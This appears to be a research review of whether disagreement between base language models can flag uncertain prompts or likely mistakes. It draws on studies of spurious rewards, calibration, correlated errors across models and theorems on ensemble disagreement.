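Training can change a model even when the rewards contain no useful guidance. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and assigned rewards at random, regardless of whether the answer was correct. Accuracy on a standard test still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct. Random rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

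The flat-reward formula describes an ideal optimum, and real training can drift from it. Shao and colleagues trace the drift to a rule in the training algorithm that limits the size of each update. They show that this rule can favour behaviour the model already produces often. The Qwen model often wrote its reasoning as code, without running it, and did better on those answers. Training with random rewards raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%.

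Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that random rewards improved Qwen's test results mainly by helping it retrieve answers it had memorised in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each test problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. Random rewards did not reliably improve Qwen's performance on newly generated arithmetic problems.

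But memorisation can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) obtained gains from random rewards on synthetic problems. They also compared two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after some training on more carefully chosen text. Both versions learned from exactly the same answers and random rewards.

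When the earlier version had written the answers, the earlier version gained an average of 0.6 points over 16 runs and the later version gained 4.5. When the later version had written the answers, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later version gained 13.7. Outcomes varied widely, and the later version's best run went from 13.5% to 80%. Since both versions had the same data and rewards, the difference in their average gains must come from the starting models.

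Faulty rewards can have similarly uneven effects. *Checking the Checkers* reports experiments that reversed the rewards on some of the questions. With 40% reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed.

These results apply only loosely to preference tuning, since mathematics problems have right answers and random rewards are noise rather than missing comparisons. But they suggest that comparing base models can understate how much the models will disagree after tuning, because an uninformative training signal may amplify a habit that one base model has and another lacks.

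### Did the base models foretell the tuned ones?

They did for Llama and Gemma, at least on agency and communion. Ordinary preference data also probably hardly address the questions used, although nobody has searched the data to confirm this. Together, these points support the proposed warning.

However, Christian and colleagues found the connection by working backwards. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* had reported the split between "Love" and "Freedom" in finished reward models, and they then looked for its source in the pretrained ones. They didn't count how many of the base models' disagreements survived tuning, so this case would look the same even if ninety-nine out of a hundred had vanished.

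Comparing base models misses some inherited leanings because all the models share them. The earlier study found that reward models tend to score more frequent English words higher. Eight of the ten models still did this for "the worst thing ever" after the study controlled for how positive or negative the words were. The preference may well come from pretraining, which trains a model to give common words higher probability.

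The study of domain shift scored its two base models before and after tuning, which allows a rough test of whether a base model's results predict those of the tuned model. Before tuning, Llama did 29 points worse on news articles than on Reddit posts, while OLMo did only about 3 points worse. After tuning on Reddit data alone, the gap was 32 points for Llama and about 1 point for OLMo, so the gaps before tuning predicted the later pattern well. But when the researchers added news summaries to the fine-tuning examples and kept the same Reddit comparisons, OLMo's gap grew to 21 points.

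The prediction failed on safety. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* also tested the models on harmful requests about violence. Before tuning, OLMo gave acceptable answers to 48% of them and Llama to 33%. After the same tuning on synthetic safety data, Llama gave acceptable answers to more than 95% and OLMo to only 63%.

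## Does disagreement between language models predict mistakes?

Disagreement between language models predicts mistakes on factual questions moderately well. These questions have known answers, so researchers can check how often a high disagreement score falls on a wrong answer. They can seldom do this for preference questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?", which have no answer key. If disagreement failed to predict mistakes even about facts, there would be little reason to trust it about preferences. But predicting factual mistakes doesn't guarantee that it will work for preferences, where several answers may be equally acceptable.

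### Ten answers from one model, or two from each of five

A common way to estimate whether a model is wrong is to ask it the same question several times and see how much its answers vary. This fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Hamidieh and colleagues tested whether other models' answers help detect such mistakes. They used five instruction-tuned models from different developers, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The ten tasks included trivia, questions about documents, school mathematics, translation and summarising. A larger Llama model marked the answers by comparing them with reference answers.

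One score measured only how much ten answers from a single model varied. The other used two answers from each of the five models and added the cross-model disagreement described earlier to the model's own variation. Both used ten answers in total, so the second had no advantage from extra sampling.

The researchers compared the scores by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If one picks a wrong answer and a right answer at random, the AUROC is the probability that the wrong one has the higher uncertainty score. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. With all the tasks and models pooled, the AUROC was 0.707 for the model's own variation and 0.746 for the combined score. The averages for six of the tasks show how much this depends on the task:

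| Task | Own variation | Disagreement alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in a conversation about a text (CoQA) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Questions that combine several documents (HotpotQA) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Questions from search-engine users (NQ-open) | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

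The CoQA figures are uncertain because each model made only three to seven mistakes. The experiment used 100 questions per task, and the models got 93% to 97% of the CoQA questions right.

On the last three tasks, disagreement alone predicted mistakes barely better than chance, and the proposed warning relies on disagreement alone. Like Jensen-Shannon divergence, its measure leaves out variation among a single model's answers, so it can be low even when a model doesn't know the answer and gives a different one every time.

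Disagreement between models was most useful when a model's own answers hardly varied. Among the most consistent third of answers, the wrong ones showed more cross-model disagreement than the right ones, and this difference persisted in the most consistent 5%. The difference shrank as the model's own answers varied more. Asking one model more times didn't work as well as asking several models. On trivia, twenty answers from Llama gave an AUROC of 0.81, while one answer from each of the five models gave 0.89.

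The models also need to differ in more than small details. When Hamidieh and colleagues replaced the other developers' models with copies of one model with random noise added, the gains were smaller overall. This fits earlier evidence that reward models from a single pretraining run are too alike.

A developer could let a model decline the questions with the highest uncertainty scores. On HotpotQA, the five models were right about 63% of the time. When they declined the most uncertain fifth of the questions, accuracy on the rest was 66.2% using each model's own variation and 69.2% using the combined score. A score that perfectly separated wrong answers from right ones would have raised it to about 79%. On TruthfulQA, accuracy was 73.0% when the models declined questions by the combined score, slightly below the roughly 74% they achieved when they answered everything.

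### Disagreement works best where right answers coincide

Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement predicted mistakes better, as measured by AUROC, on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right (a correlation of 0.72) than on tasks where each model succeeded on different questions. One might instead expect disagreement to be most informative on tasks where the models often disagree.

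One explanation for why disagreement predicts mistakes is that a factual question has one correct answer but many possible wrong ones. Five models that know the capital of Australia will all answer "Canberra", while models that don't may guess Sydney, Melbourne or Perth. Disagreement is therefore a sign that some of the models don't know the answer. This doesn't apply to summaries, because good summaries can also differ.

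Disagreement can also mislead when one model is much better than the others. Llama was the most accurate of the five at school mathematics, with 69% right, while two of the others scored below 40%. For Llama, disagreement had an AUROC of 0.35, so its right answers usually drew more disagreement than its wrong ones. Adding disagreement to Llama's own variation reduced the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63. Qwen had the same problem on summaries, where its accuracy was 48% and no other model's was above 20%.

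But comparing a model with weaker ones can sometimes help. On trivia, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters improved the uncertainty scores of a Qwen model with 32 billion. Perhaps the weaker models answered enough questions correctly to agree with most of the Qwen model's correct answers.

### When the second model only reads the answer

Gorbett and Jana tested cross-model perplexity, which measures how improbable the first model's answer is under a second model. They formed pairs from seven instruction-tuned models, ranging from 270 million to 8 billion parameters, and used up to 2,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. They mainly compared this measure with the first model's average entropy over its own answer.

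On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.727, against 0.595 for the first model's own entropy. It did better in 12 of 15 model pairings. The largest gain came from measuring the perplexity of OLMo-3-7B's answers under Qwen2.5-7B, which raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.90. On school mathematics, cross-model perplexity averaged 0.623 and entropy averaged 0.584. On trivia, however, entropy did better, both when the prompt included a relevant passage (0.732 against 0.656) and when it didn't (0.779 against 0.750).

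Gorbett and Jana also had the second model write its own answer and checked whether the two answers matched. This cruder measure often predicted mistakes better than cross-model perplexity did. Across pairs whose accuracies differed by more than five points, its AUROC on school mathematics was 0.898, compared with 0.623 for cross-model perplexity. This is probably partly because perplexity averages over every token of a worked solution, while the cruder measure uses only the final result. The finding suggests comparing base models on their final answers instead of on every token.

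Another part of the reason is that the second model was often much stronger. Qwen2.5-7B solved 90% of the mathematics problems, so an answer that differed from Qwen's was usually wrong. Gorbett and Jana never tested a second model that was less accurate than the first. They argue that different training is enough and that a stronger model isn't necessary on MMLU, because pairs 6 points apart in accuracy did as well as pairs 47 points apart. On trivia questions that came with a passage, though, larger accuracy gaps helped.

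Their detailed results for evenly matched models are less encouraging. In all five pairings across the benchmarks where the two models' accuracies were within five points of each other, the first model's own entropy predicted its mistakes better than the second model's perplexity did. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity on trivia answers from Mistral-7B, which was almost equally accurate, had an AUROC of 0.42, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own entropy. Five pairings are too few to be conclusive, and Hamidieh and colleagues had more success with similar models by comparing the meanings of sampled answers. But the proposal would normally compare base models of similar ability, so these results are a concern.

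Gorbett and Jana also used the signal to decide when to pass a question to the stronger model. They measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models this recovered, averaged over every possible share of questions passed on. Choosing questions at random would recover 50%. On MMLU, cross-model perplexity recovered 80% and the first model's own entropy recovered 55%. On school mathematics, the figures were 63% and 58%. For preferences, one could similarly pass the prompts the models disagree on most to human judges, although the judges may also disagree with one another.

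### Should one compare base models or tuned ones?

Both studies used instruction-tuned models. Base models are usually better calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match their accuracy more closely, and this affects what disagreement between them means.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and tuned versions of six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU. They grouped the models' probabilities into ten bands and calculated the average gap between probability and accuracy. The gap was about 6 percentage points for the base models, about 19 for the tuned versions with the same plain prompt, and 22 for the tuned versions with the usual chat formatting. Tuning had nevertheless made the models slightly more accurate. The gap varied widely between models. With chat formatting,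 it was 42 points for the smaller Gemma model and 11 for the larger Llama.

The same pattern holds when models answer in their own words. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers per question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models, which had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence. Many tuned models were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the version fine-tuned on example answers was still fairly well calibrated, but the version also trained with direct preference optimization was not.

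Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to what each kind of training rewards. Suppose a base model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Lowering its confidence in those answers would reduce its prediction error, so pretraining tends to make that correction, but preference tuning doesn't reward it. Another likely cause of overconfidence, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), is that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which encourages developers to train models that guess.

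Base models also lost their calibration on mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering, so it is safer to compare them on short, direct answers. Their answers may depend less on phrasing than those of chat models. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to paraphrases of a question than the base version was.

Good calibration seems to favour measuring base models, but it also means that they can express ignorance without disagreeing with each other. Suppose two base models both give a 50% probability to the US having entered the Second World War in 1941 and 50% to 1942, so their divergence is zero. If tuning then makes one model 95% sure of 1941 and the other 95% sure of 1942, the divergence rises to 0.71 bits, revealing a doubt that each base model had already expressed in its own probabilities.

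Hamidieh and colleagues found disagreement most useful for answers that models gave with unwarranted confidence. Well-calibrated base models should give fewer of these, so disagreement may predict their mistakes less well than those of tuned models, though neither study tested this. A developer who compares base models should at least check each model's own entropy as well as the divergence between them.

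Calibration also means less on questions of value. A base model learns to predict its training text. Different collections of text mostly give the same date for a historical event, but they can differ in how often they praise love or freedom. Two base models could therefore each predict their own collection perfectly and still disagree about the greatest thing ever.

### From one right answer to many acceptable ones

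In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove why disagreement predicts mistakes on questions with one right answer, and show why the proof fails when there are several right answers. They define epistemic uncertainty as the KL divergence between the true distribution of answers and the averaged prediction of several models. If only one answer is right, this equals −log of the probability that the averaged prediction gives to that answer.

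Strong disagreement then guarantees a large error. The Jensen-Shannon divergence can't exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, so a high divergence means the average spreads its probability widely and can't give much to the right answer. For the 95% and 5% models in the earlier yes/no example, the average gives the right answer only 50%, whether that is yes or no. Agreement makes a small error probable, but not certain, if the models are accurate on average.

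Suppose that one model always answers "Love", the other always answers "Freedom", and half of all judges prefer each answer. The divergence is as high as it can be for two models, yet the averaged prediction matches the judges exactly, so by this definition there is no epistemic uncertainty.

This example is slightly unfair to the proposal, because developers tune a single base model, not the average, and each model in the example is far from the judges' even split. Whenever two models give different distributions, at least one of them must fail to match the judges as a group. But this mismatch often doesn't matter. Someone who asks for one word, for example, may be equally happy with either.

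Tomov and colleagues also tested uncertainty measures on questions with several correct answers and found that they did little better than chance. The test compared models' answers with probabilities based on how often facts appear together in text. For the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*, these were 67% for Elsa and 33% for Anna. A model that always answers "Elsa" therefore counts as partly wrong, although its answer is always correct. This standard seems too strict for most practical purposes.

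*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) avoids this problem by accepting any valid answer. It uses 539 questions in matched versions, one with a single right answer and another with several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The researchers tested 16 ways of estimating one model's uncertainty and scored how well each separated wrong answers from right ones, with 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. All 16 did worse when several answers were valid. The method that did best on single-answer questions scored 0.64 on those and 0.39 on the versions with several answers. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that their method, which does compare models, has the same weakness.

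Knowing which questions have several good answers may help predict mistakes. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding this information improved error prediction for every model and uncertainty measure it tried. For preferences, a few judgements on each disputed prompt could provide it. If 95% of judges prefer one of two answers, five judges will be unanimous about 77% of the time, compared with about 6% if judges are evenly split. When judges nearly all agree, a preference question resembles a factual one, and the case for treating disagreement between models as a sign of error is much stronger.

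Zhang and colleagues give some idea of how often disagreement about values is harmless. When five OpenAI models disagreed strongly on a request, all five answers complied with the company's specification 17.9% of the time. In one case, a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence. Every model declined to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways to stay protected. Zhang and colleagues see this as a gap in the specification, which doesn't distinguish the more helpful refusals from the others. The disagreement is useful if judges would consistently prefer the more helpful refusals, but a false alarm if they would have no preference.

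At least one answer failed on 82.1% of these requests, compared with 23.9% of randomly drawn ones. This supports the warning less strongly than it appears to, because more varied answers are more likely to include a bad one even if the average answer is no worse. If each answer has a 5% chance of failing, five identical answers include a failure 5% of the time, while five independent ones do so about 23% of the time.

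Success on factual questions also creates a problem for the proposal. The warning is supposed to find prompts where preference data leave behaviour open, but base models also disagree where some of them lack knowledge. The better disagreement is at detecting this ignorance, the more of the flagged prompts will require better knowledge, which more preference data won't supply. Developers would have to separate these prompts out, for instance by first removing questions that have a checkable answer.

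## When do models agree although they should be unsure?

Models give the same unfounded answer often enough that low disagreement on a prompt is weak evidence that the answer is well founded. In one ensemble, most of the reward models favoured lists even though the comparisons gave them no reason to, and larger studies of factual questions find that models from rival companies make the same mistakes. There are also theoretical reasons to expect disagreement to shrink as models improve, even without any new information about what judges want.

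### The same wrong answers

If two models made mistakes for unrelated reasons, their wrong answers would match only as often as chance predicts. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, so that two good models wouldn't count as similar just for being right. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so random errors would match a third of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

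Models from the same company matched more often. Pairs of accurate models also matched more often than pairs of inaccurate ones, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies and, where they knew them, shared architectures and similar sizes. Models from different companies can also behave alike. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection.

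The questions may explain part of this agreement. A strong model can often rule out two wrong options but choose the third, so strong models' errors tend to coincide on the most plausible wrong option. And if the answer key is wrong, good models will give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions, a task closer to preference data because it requires judgement. The models' deviations from human ratings correlated at about 0.65. The true correlation is probably lower, because the researchers compared every model with the same human ratings, and an odd rating shifts all the models' deviations in the same direction.

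More recent models show a similar pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. There is no chance level to compare this with, and the figure is inflated if it includes questions that only one model failed. Similarity between models depended more on ability than on developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 was grouped with Gemini 3.1 Pro and not with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

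The same data partly support the proposed warning. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on only 5, so a unanimous answer was right at least 95% of the time. But on the other 205 questions, two thirds of the test, some models were right and others were wrong. The weaker models probably caused many of these splits, since the two weakest scored below 60%. A large set of models with uneven accuracy can therefore make unanimity fairly reliable, but it also triggers the warning on most questions.

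*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) mainly examines how often one model agrees with itself. On most graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Ding then ran three Claude models on 46 of the same questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of them and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those (67%). Randomly reshuffling the answers while preserving each model's habits, such as avoiding option D, would have produced matches about 31% of the time. With only 15 shared errors, this result is weak evidence on its own.

 

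But Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a similar result, matching GPT-4.1 on 10 of 14 shared errors (71%), where reshuffling predicted 38%. Claude Opus 4.7 matched it on 6 of 12, which could be chance. Both companies' models tended to repeat the shared errors from sample to sample, so checking each model's own variation would have missed many of them too.

### How much error two models share

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a short formula to separate two causes of shared error. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two models accept as true, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Then

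shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap two independent models would have by coincidence. The second is the extra overlap from making the same kinds of mistake.

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both models accept 0.5% of the false claims, and disagreement exposes nine tenths of the better model's mistakes. If the worse model accepts every false claim that the better one does, the overlap reaches its maximum of 5%, and disagreement exposes none of the better model's mistakes. Each model's accuracy is the same in both cases, so a developer can't predict from accuracy alone how many mistakes disagreement will expose.

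Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlation in 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. For this comparison they used probes, simple classifiers that label a claim true or false from a model's internal activations instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, the correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the shared error was nearly the same, at 9.8% of false claims within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of probe, the shared error was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

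According to the formula, two models that each accept 20% of false claims, roughly the error rate in this experiment, would both accept 4% of them by chance even if their errors were uncorrelated. Lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 therefore only reduces the total from 9.8% to 8.2%. Some cross-family pairs in the experiment also included less accurate models, which offset part of that reduction. Shared error ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of the two models matters far more than whether they come from different families.

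Diversity should matter more for accurate models, because their errors rarely overlap by chance. In the example with error rates of 10% and 5%, the same reduction in ρ lowers the shared error by about a quarter, from 2.9% to 2.2%. But disagreement would still miss 44% of the better model's errors. In the measurement with two probes, it missed more, about 60% of the more accurate probe's errors.

Models also agreed on false claims in their written answers. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. On the simplest dataset, which contained plain factual statements, the share was under 3%.

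Some shared errors can be found without an answer key. If two models both accept "Sixty-one is larger than seventty-two" and also accept "Sixty-one is smaller than seventty-two", both are wrong about one of the claims. With the same correction for yes-saying, this check caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in written answers, depending on the dataset. One could similarly ask base models whether love is greater than freedom and whether freedom is greater than love. But if both models accept the false claim in a pair and reject the true one, their answers are as consistent as correct answers would be. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no analysis of unlabelled verdicts alone can find such errors.

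### Agreement about things that don't exist

Models should be unsure when they answer questions about an invented concept, because there is nothing to know about it. In *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), one model made up a concept in a subject such as physics, wrote a four-option question about it and marked one option as correct. A second model then answered the question. Among 13 tuned models, the answer matched the marked option 54% of the time, against 25% by chance. When the first model wrote a paragraph about the concept before writing the question, the match rate rose to 86%, although the second model never saw the paragraph.

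The questions did contain hints. For example, the marked option was often the longest in the versions based on a paragraph. But picking the longest option didn't match the models' scores, and three AI researchers who tried to guess the answers did much worse than the models.

This is one of the few relevant experiments that included base models. The untuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did about as well as the tuned ones, so the agreement doesn't depend on instruction tuning. Older models, such as GPT-NeoX 20B, scored near chance. Zhou and colleagues suspect the pretraining text is responsible. That seems plausible, but older models may also have scored poorly because they were bad at multiple-choice questions in general.

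Models can also give similar answers when many different ones would be acceptable. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models' answers overlap even on fully open-ended requests. In a re-examination of that paper, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The models described time as a river in 80.5% of their answers.

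Schaeffer and colleagues think the earlier work overstated its case. Of the 12 topics they tried, time produced some of the least varied answers. The earlier work also treated two answers as converging if their similarity score exceeded 0.8. But 20% to 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas scored above that just because they responded to the same prompt. A developer who measures disagreement by text similarity could therefore see agreement where there is none.

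The models do agree on river metaphors, though, and this is probably harmless. Their agreement suggests that switching between these models would seldom change the metaphor, but it doesn't suggest that judges would choose a river over a thief or a tide.

### Why disagreement can shrink in larger models

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, starts from the fact that the average predictions of large groups of networks can agree even when the individual networks disagree. Suppose that, on a yes/no question, half of all possible trained networks give "yes" a probability of 95% and the other half give it 5%. Two networks from opposite halves diverge by 0.71 bits. If we average the predictions within each of two random groups of 100 networks, each average will typically fall within a few points of 50%. Averages of 45.5% and 54.5% diverge by only 0.006 bits, and the divergence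 approaches zero as the groups grow.

The networks inside each group still disagree as much as ever. The total splits exactly into two parts:

total disagreement = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

Anyone who sees only the groups' averages can measure only the first part.

Kirsch hypothesizes that a single large network behaves somewhat like such a group, because its layers average over many internal components that could each support a different prediction. Separately trained large networks would then agree on inputs where small ones differ. In Kirsch's experiments on handwritten digits, wider networks did disagree less at similar accuracy, even when shown pictures of clothing. Kirsch also extracted ten subnetworks from one wide network by switching off selected weights. Their disagreement nearly matched that of ten separately trained networks, as the hypothesis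 predicts, though Kirsch notes that other explanations are possible.

Disagreement can still be useful when it shrinks. As the digit networks grew wider, they disagreed less, but their disagreement became slightly better at separating clothing from digits. When Kirsch grouped 24 networks trained on ordinary photographs into increasingly large ensembles, disagreement between the ensembles gradually became less useful for recognising unfamiliar images. Collapse undermines a warning that uses a fixed threshold, but one that ranks prompts from most to least disputed may still work.

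*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) is the closest test for language models. It compared Pythia models trained from five random seeds at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters, throughout pretraining. The models first became more alike as they learned how common each word is, then diverged sharply as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest ones never did.

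The models converged most on frequent words and on function words such as "the", and less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they ended pretraining further apart than they had started. This is mildly encouraging for prompts like the "greatest thing" question, where the answer is a noun. But these models are tiny by current standards, and it isn't safe to assume the trend holds for models a thousand times larger.

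Some of this convergence is also justified. Two models that predicted the same body of text perfectly would have to be identical, and their agreement about how texts continue would be correct. But they would agree just as closely on prompts where nobody knows what judges prefer.

### A theorem about disagreement

Young (2026) argues in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that disagreement between trained networks depends on how developers train them, not on how much is unknown. To adapt Young's main example to preferences, suppose that either all judges favour "Love" or all favour "Freedom", with even odds, and call this unknown fact J. The preference data contain only comparisons between summaries, which J does not affect.

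A million such comparisons leave the uncertainty about J at exactly 1 bit, while a single judgement between "Love" and "Freedom" removes it. The uncertainty is epistemic, because someone who knew J would have none. But it doesn't fit the usual definition, because more data of the same kind never reduces it. Young therefore distinguishes uncertainty that more data can reduce from uncertainty that requires different data. If one comparison in 100,000 bears on J, a developer who collects comparisons at random needs about 100,000 of them before they help much.

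The theorem about ensembles rests on three assumptions:

1. The models can represent the best possible prediction given the data, and only that prediction minimises the average log loss. The average runs over many problems, with a new J each time.
2. With enough training, every model approaches that prediction, whatever its random seed.
3. The disagreement measure is bounded, varies continuously with the predictions and is zero when all models agree. Jensen-Shannon divergence qualifies if the number of possible answers is finite.

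J is "Love" in half the problems and "Freedom" in the other half, and nothing in the data distinguishes them, so the best prediction gives each answer a probability of 50%. By the second assumption, every model approaches this prediction, so by the third assumption, their disagreement approaches zero. But training the models doesn't change how much information the data contain about J, so the true uncertainty remains 1 bit. Adding more models doesn't help, because they all approach the same prediction.

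In a useful ensemble, half the members would be certain of "Love" and half of "Freedom", and their divergence would be the correct 1 bit. But each member would have a worse average log loss than a model that hedges, so successful training removes the differences that would have indicated uncertainty.

Young confirmed this with ensembles of eight small networks on a noisier version of the problem. The true uncertainty was 0.368 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The networks' disagreement fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000.

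Pretraining resembles this setting. Some writers praise love and others praise freedom, so a model that predicts their text well must give some probability to both. Another model that learns the same text equally well will give the same probabilities. Their agreement reflects the mix of opinions in the text and isn't evidence of which opinion a particular group of judges holds.

Young's second result concerns the opposite situation, in which many solutions fit the data equally well. Take a linear model with more weights than training examples, start it from random weights with standard deviation α, and train it until it fits the data exactly. Training changes only the combinations of weights that the data constrain, and the rest keep their random starting values. Across many such models, the variance of the prediction for a new input x is

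α² · ‖Px‖²

where Px is the part of x that lies in directions the data leave free. Suppose there are two weights and every training input is (1, 0), so the data determine only the first weight. The models then agree perfectly on the input (1, 0). On (0.6, 0.8) their variance is 0.64α², and on (0, 1) it is α².

If the true weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, the correct variance is τ² · ‖Px‖². The ensemble's variance is off by a factor of (α/τ)². Doubling α, which is only a training setting, quadruples the disagreement without adding any uncertainty about the true weights.

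Young concludes that disagreement tracks the training procedure in both situations, which seems too strong for the second. With α fixed, disagreement is proportional to the correct variance, so it ranks inputs correctly even when its size is wrong. That ranking is enough for a developer deciding which prompts to label first.

The formula supports the intuition behind the proposal. If we replace the random starting weights with different pretrained models, the tuned models would keep their initial differences wherever the comparisons impose no constraint. This is the linear counterpart of tuning with a flat reward.

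Still, the starting differences can have causes unrelated to uncertainty. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* compares 410-million-parameter Pythia models that differ only in their seed. Two of the nine added seeds had sudden jumps in loss during pretraining, and those two models ended up much further from the others. Including either one in an ensemble would raise the measured disagreement because of a training accident.

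### Do these results apply to base models?

One reply is that ensembles can be built to avoid the problem. Ian Osband and colleagues showed in 2018, as Young acknowledges, that ensemble members can act as samples from the correct posterior if each starts from a random draw from the prior and training keeps it anchored to that draw. In the linear example, this means setting α equal to τ. The KL penalty in preference tuning is loosely similar because it ties each policy to its own starting model.

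But the starting models would also have to fairly represent the range of preferences that judges might plausibly have. Developers instead choose from the models that companies have released, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and these could disagree much more or much less than our uncertainty about judges' preferences warrants.

The collapse theorem assumes that every model approaches the same prediction, which is reasonable for models that differ only in their seed. Models from different developers also differ in their training text, filtering and architecture, so they can keep disagreeing however long they train. The models that split between "Love" and "Freedom" came from different developers, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them. An ensemble that spans several developers should be less prone to collapse than one whose models differ only in their seed.

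Such an ensemble then largely measures how the developers' bodies of text differ. This could still be a useful guide if the texts differ most on questions that divide judges or that preference data cover poorly, but no one has shown that they do.

Comparing base models makes overlap between their pretraining texts the main weakness of the proposal. A tuned model's answers depend partly on its developer's own examples and comparisons, so two tuned models can differ even if they learned from the same web pages. A base model's predictions depend on little besides its pretraining text. If several developers use largely the same pages, their base models will share those pages' omissions and exaggerations. Text written by older chatbots, which some developers now include, adds to the overlap.

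The earlier question about two interacting medicines is a worrying case because adding a sixth or seventh model trained on the same confident medical websites won't reveal that judges might want caution. Shared gaps in training data have the same effect. Only one of the 15 models in the Colombian test correctly answered a question about a 2024 court ruling, and Manrique and colleagues attribute the failures to training data that ended too early.

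### How much is agreement worth?

A rough calculation suggests that agreement should change a developer's mind less than disagreement does. Suppose the preference data leave 20% of prompts open, and the base models diverge on 40% of those prompts and 20% of the others. The 40% is about the share of errors that a second probe exposed in the experiment by Gorbett and colleagues. Out of 1,000 prompts, the models then diverge on 80 of the 200 open ones and 160 of the 800 settled ones.

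In an example with invented rates, the chance that a prompt is open rises from 20% to 33% when the models diverge, but falls only to 16% when they agree. The real rates could be better or worse, but agreement can't be very reassuring if the models share most of their blind spots.

Agreement among base models is more trustworthy on plain facts than on matters of tone, caution or value. The tests above found few false claims among those that the models jointly accepted, but on tone, caution and value, base models mostly reproduce what people tend to write. A developer can find out how far to trust agreement on these matters by asking judges about a random sample of the prompts on which the models agree. A sample of only disputed prompts would leave out every case where the models agree but should be unsure.

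## Does averaging or stacking show more of the uncertainty?

Stacking usually preserves more of the disagreement between models than Bayesian model averaging does, but equal weights are probably safer than either for a warning about unfamiliar prompts. Stacking and Bayesian model averaging both set the models' weights using prompts with known answers, whereas the warning is about prompts without them. Whichever method developers use, they need to keep each model's own prediction, because the combined prediction doesn't show whether the models disagreed.

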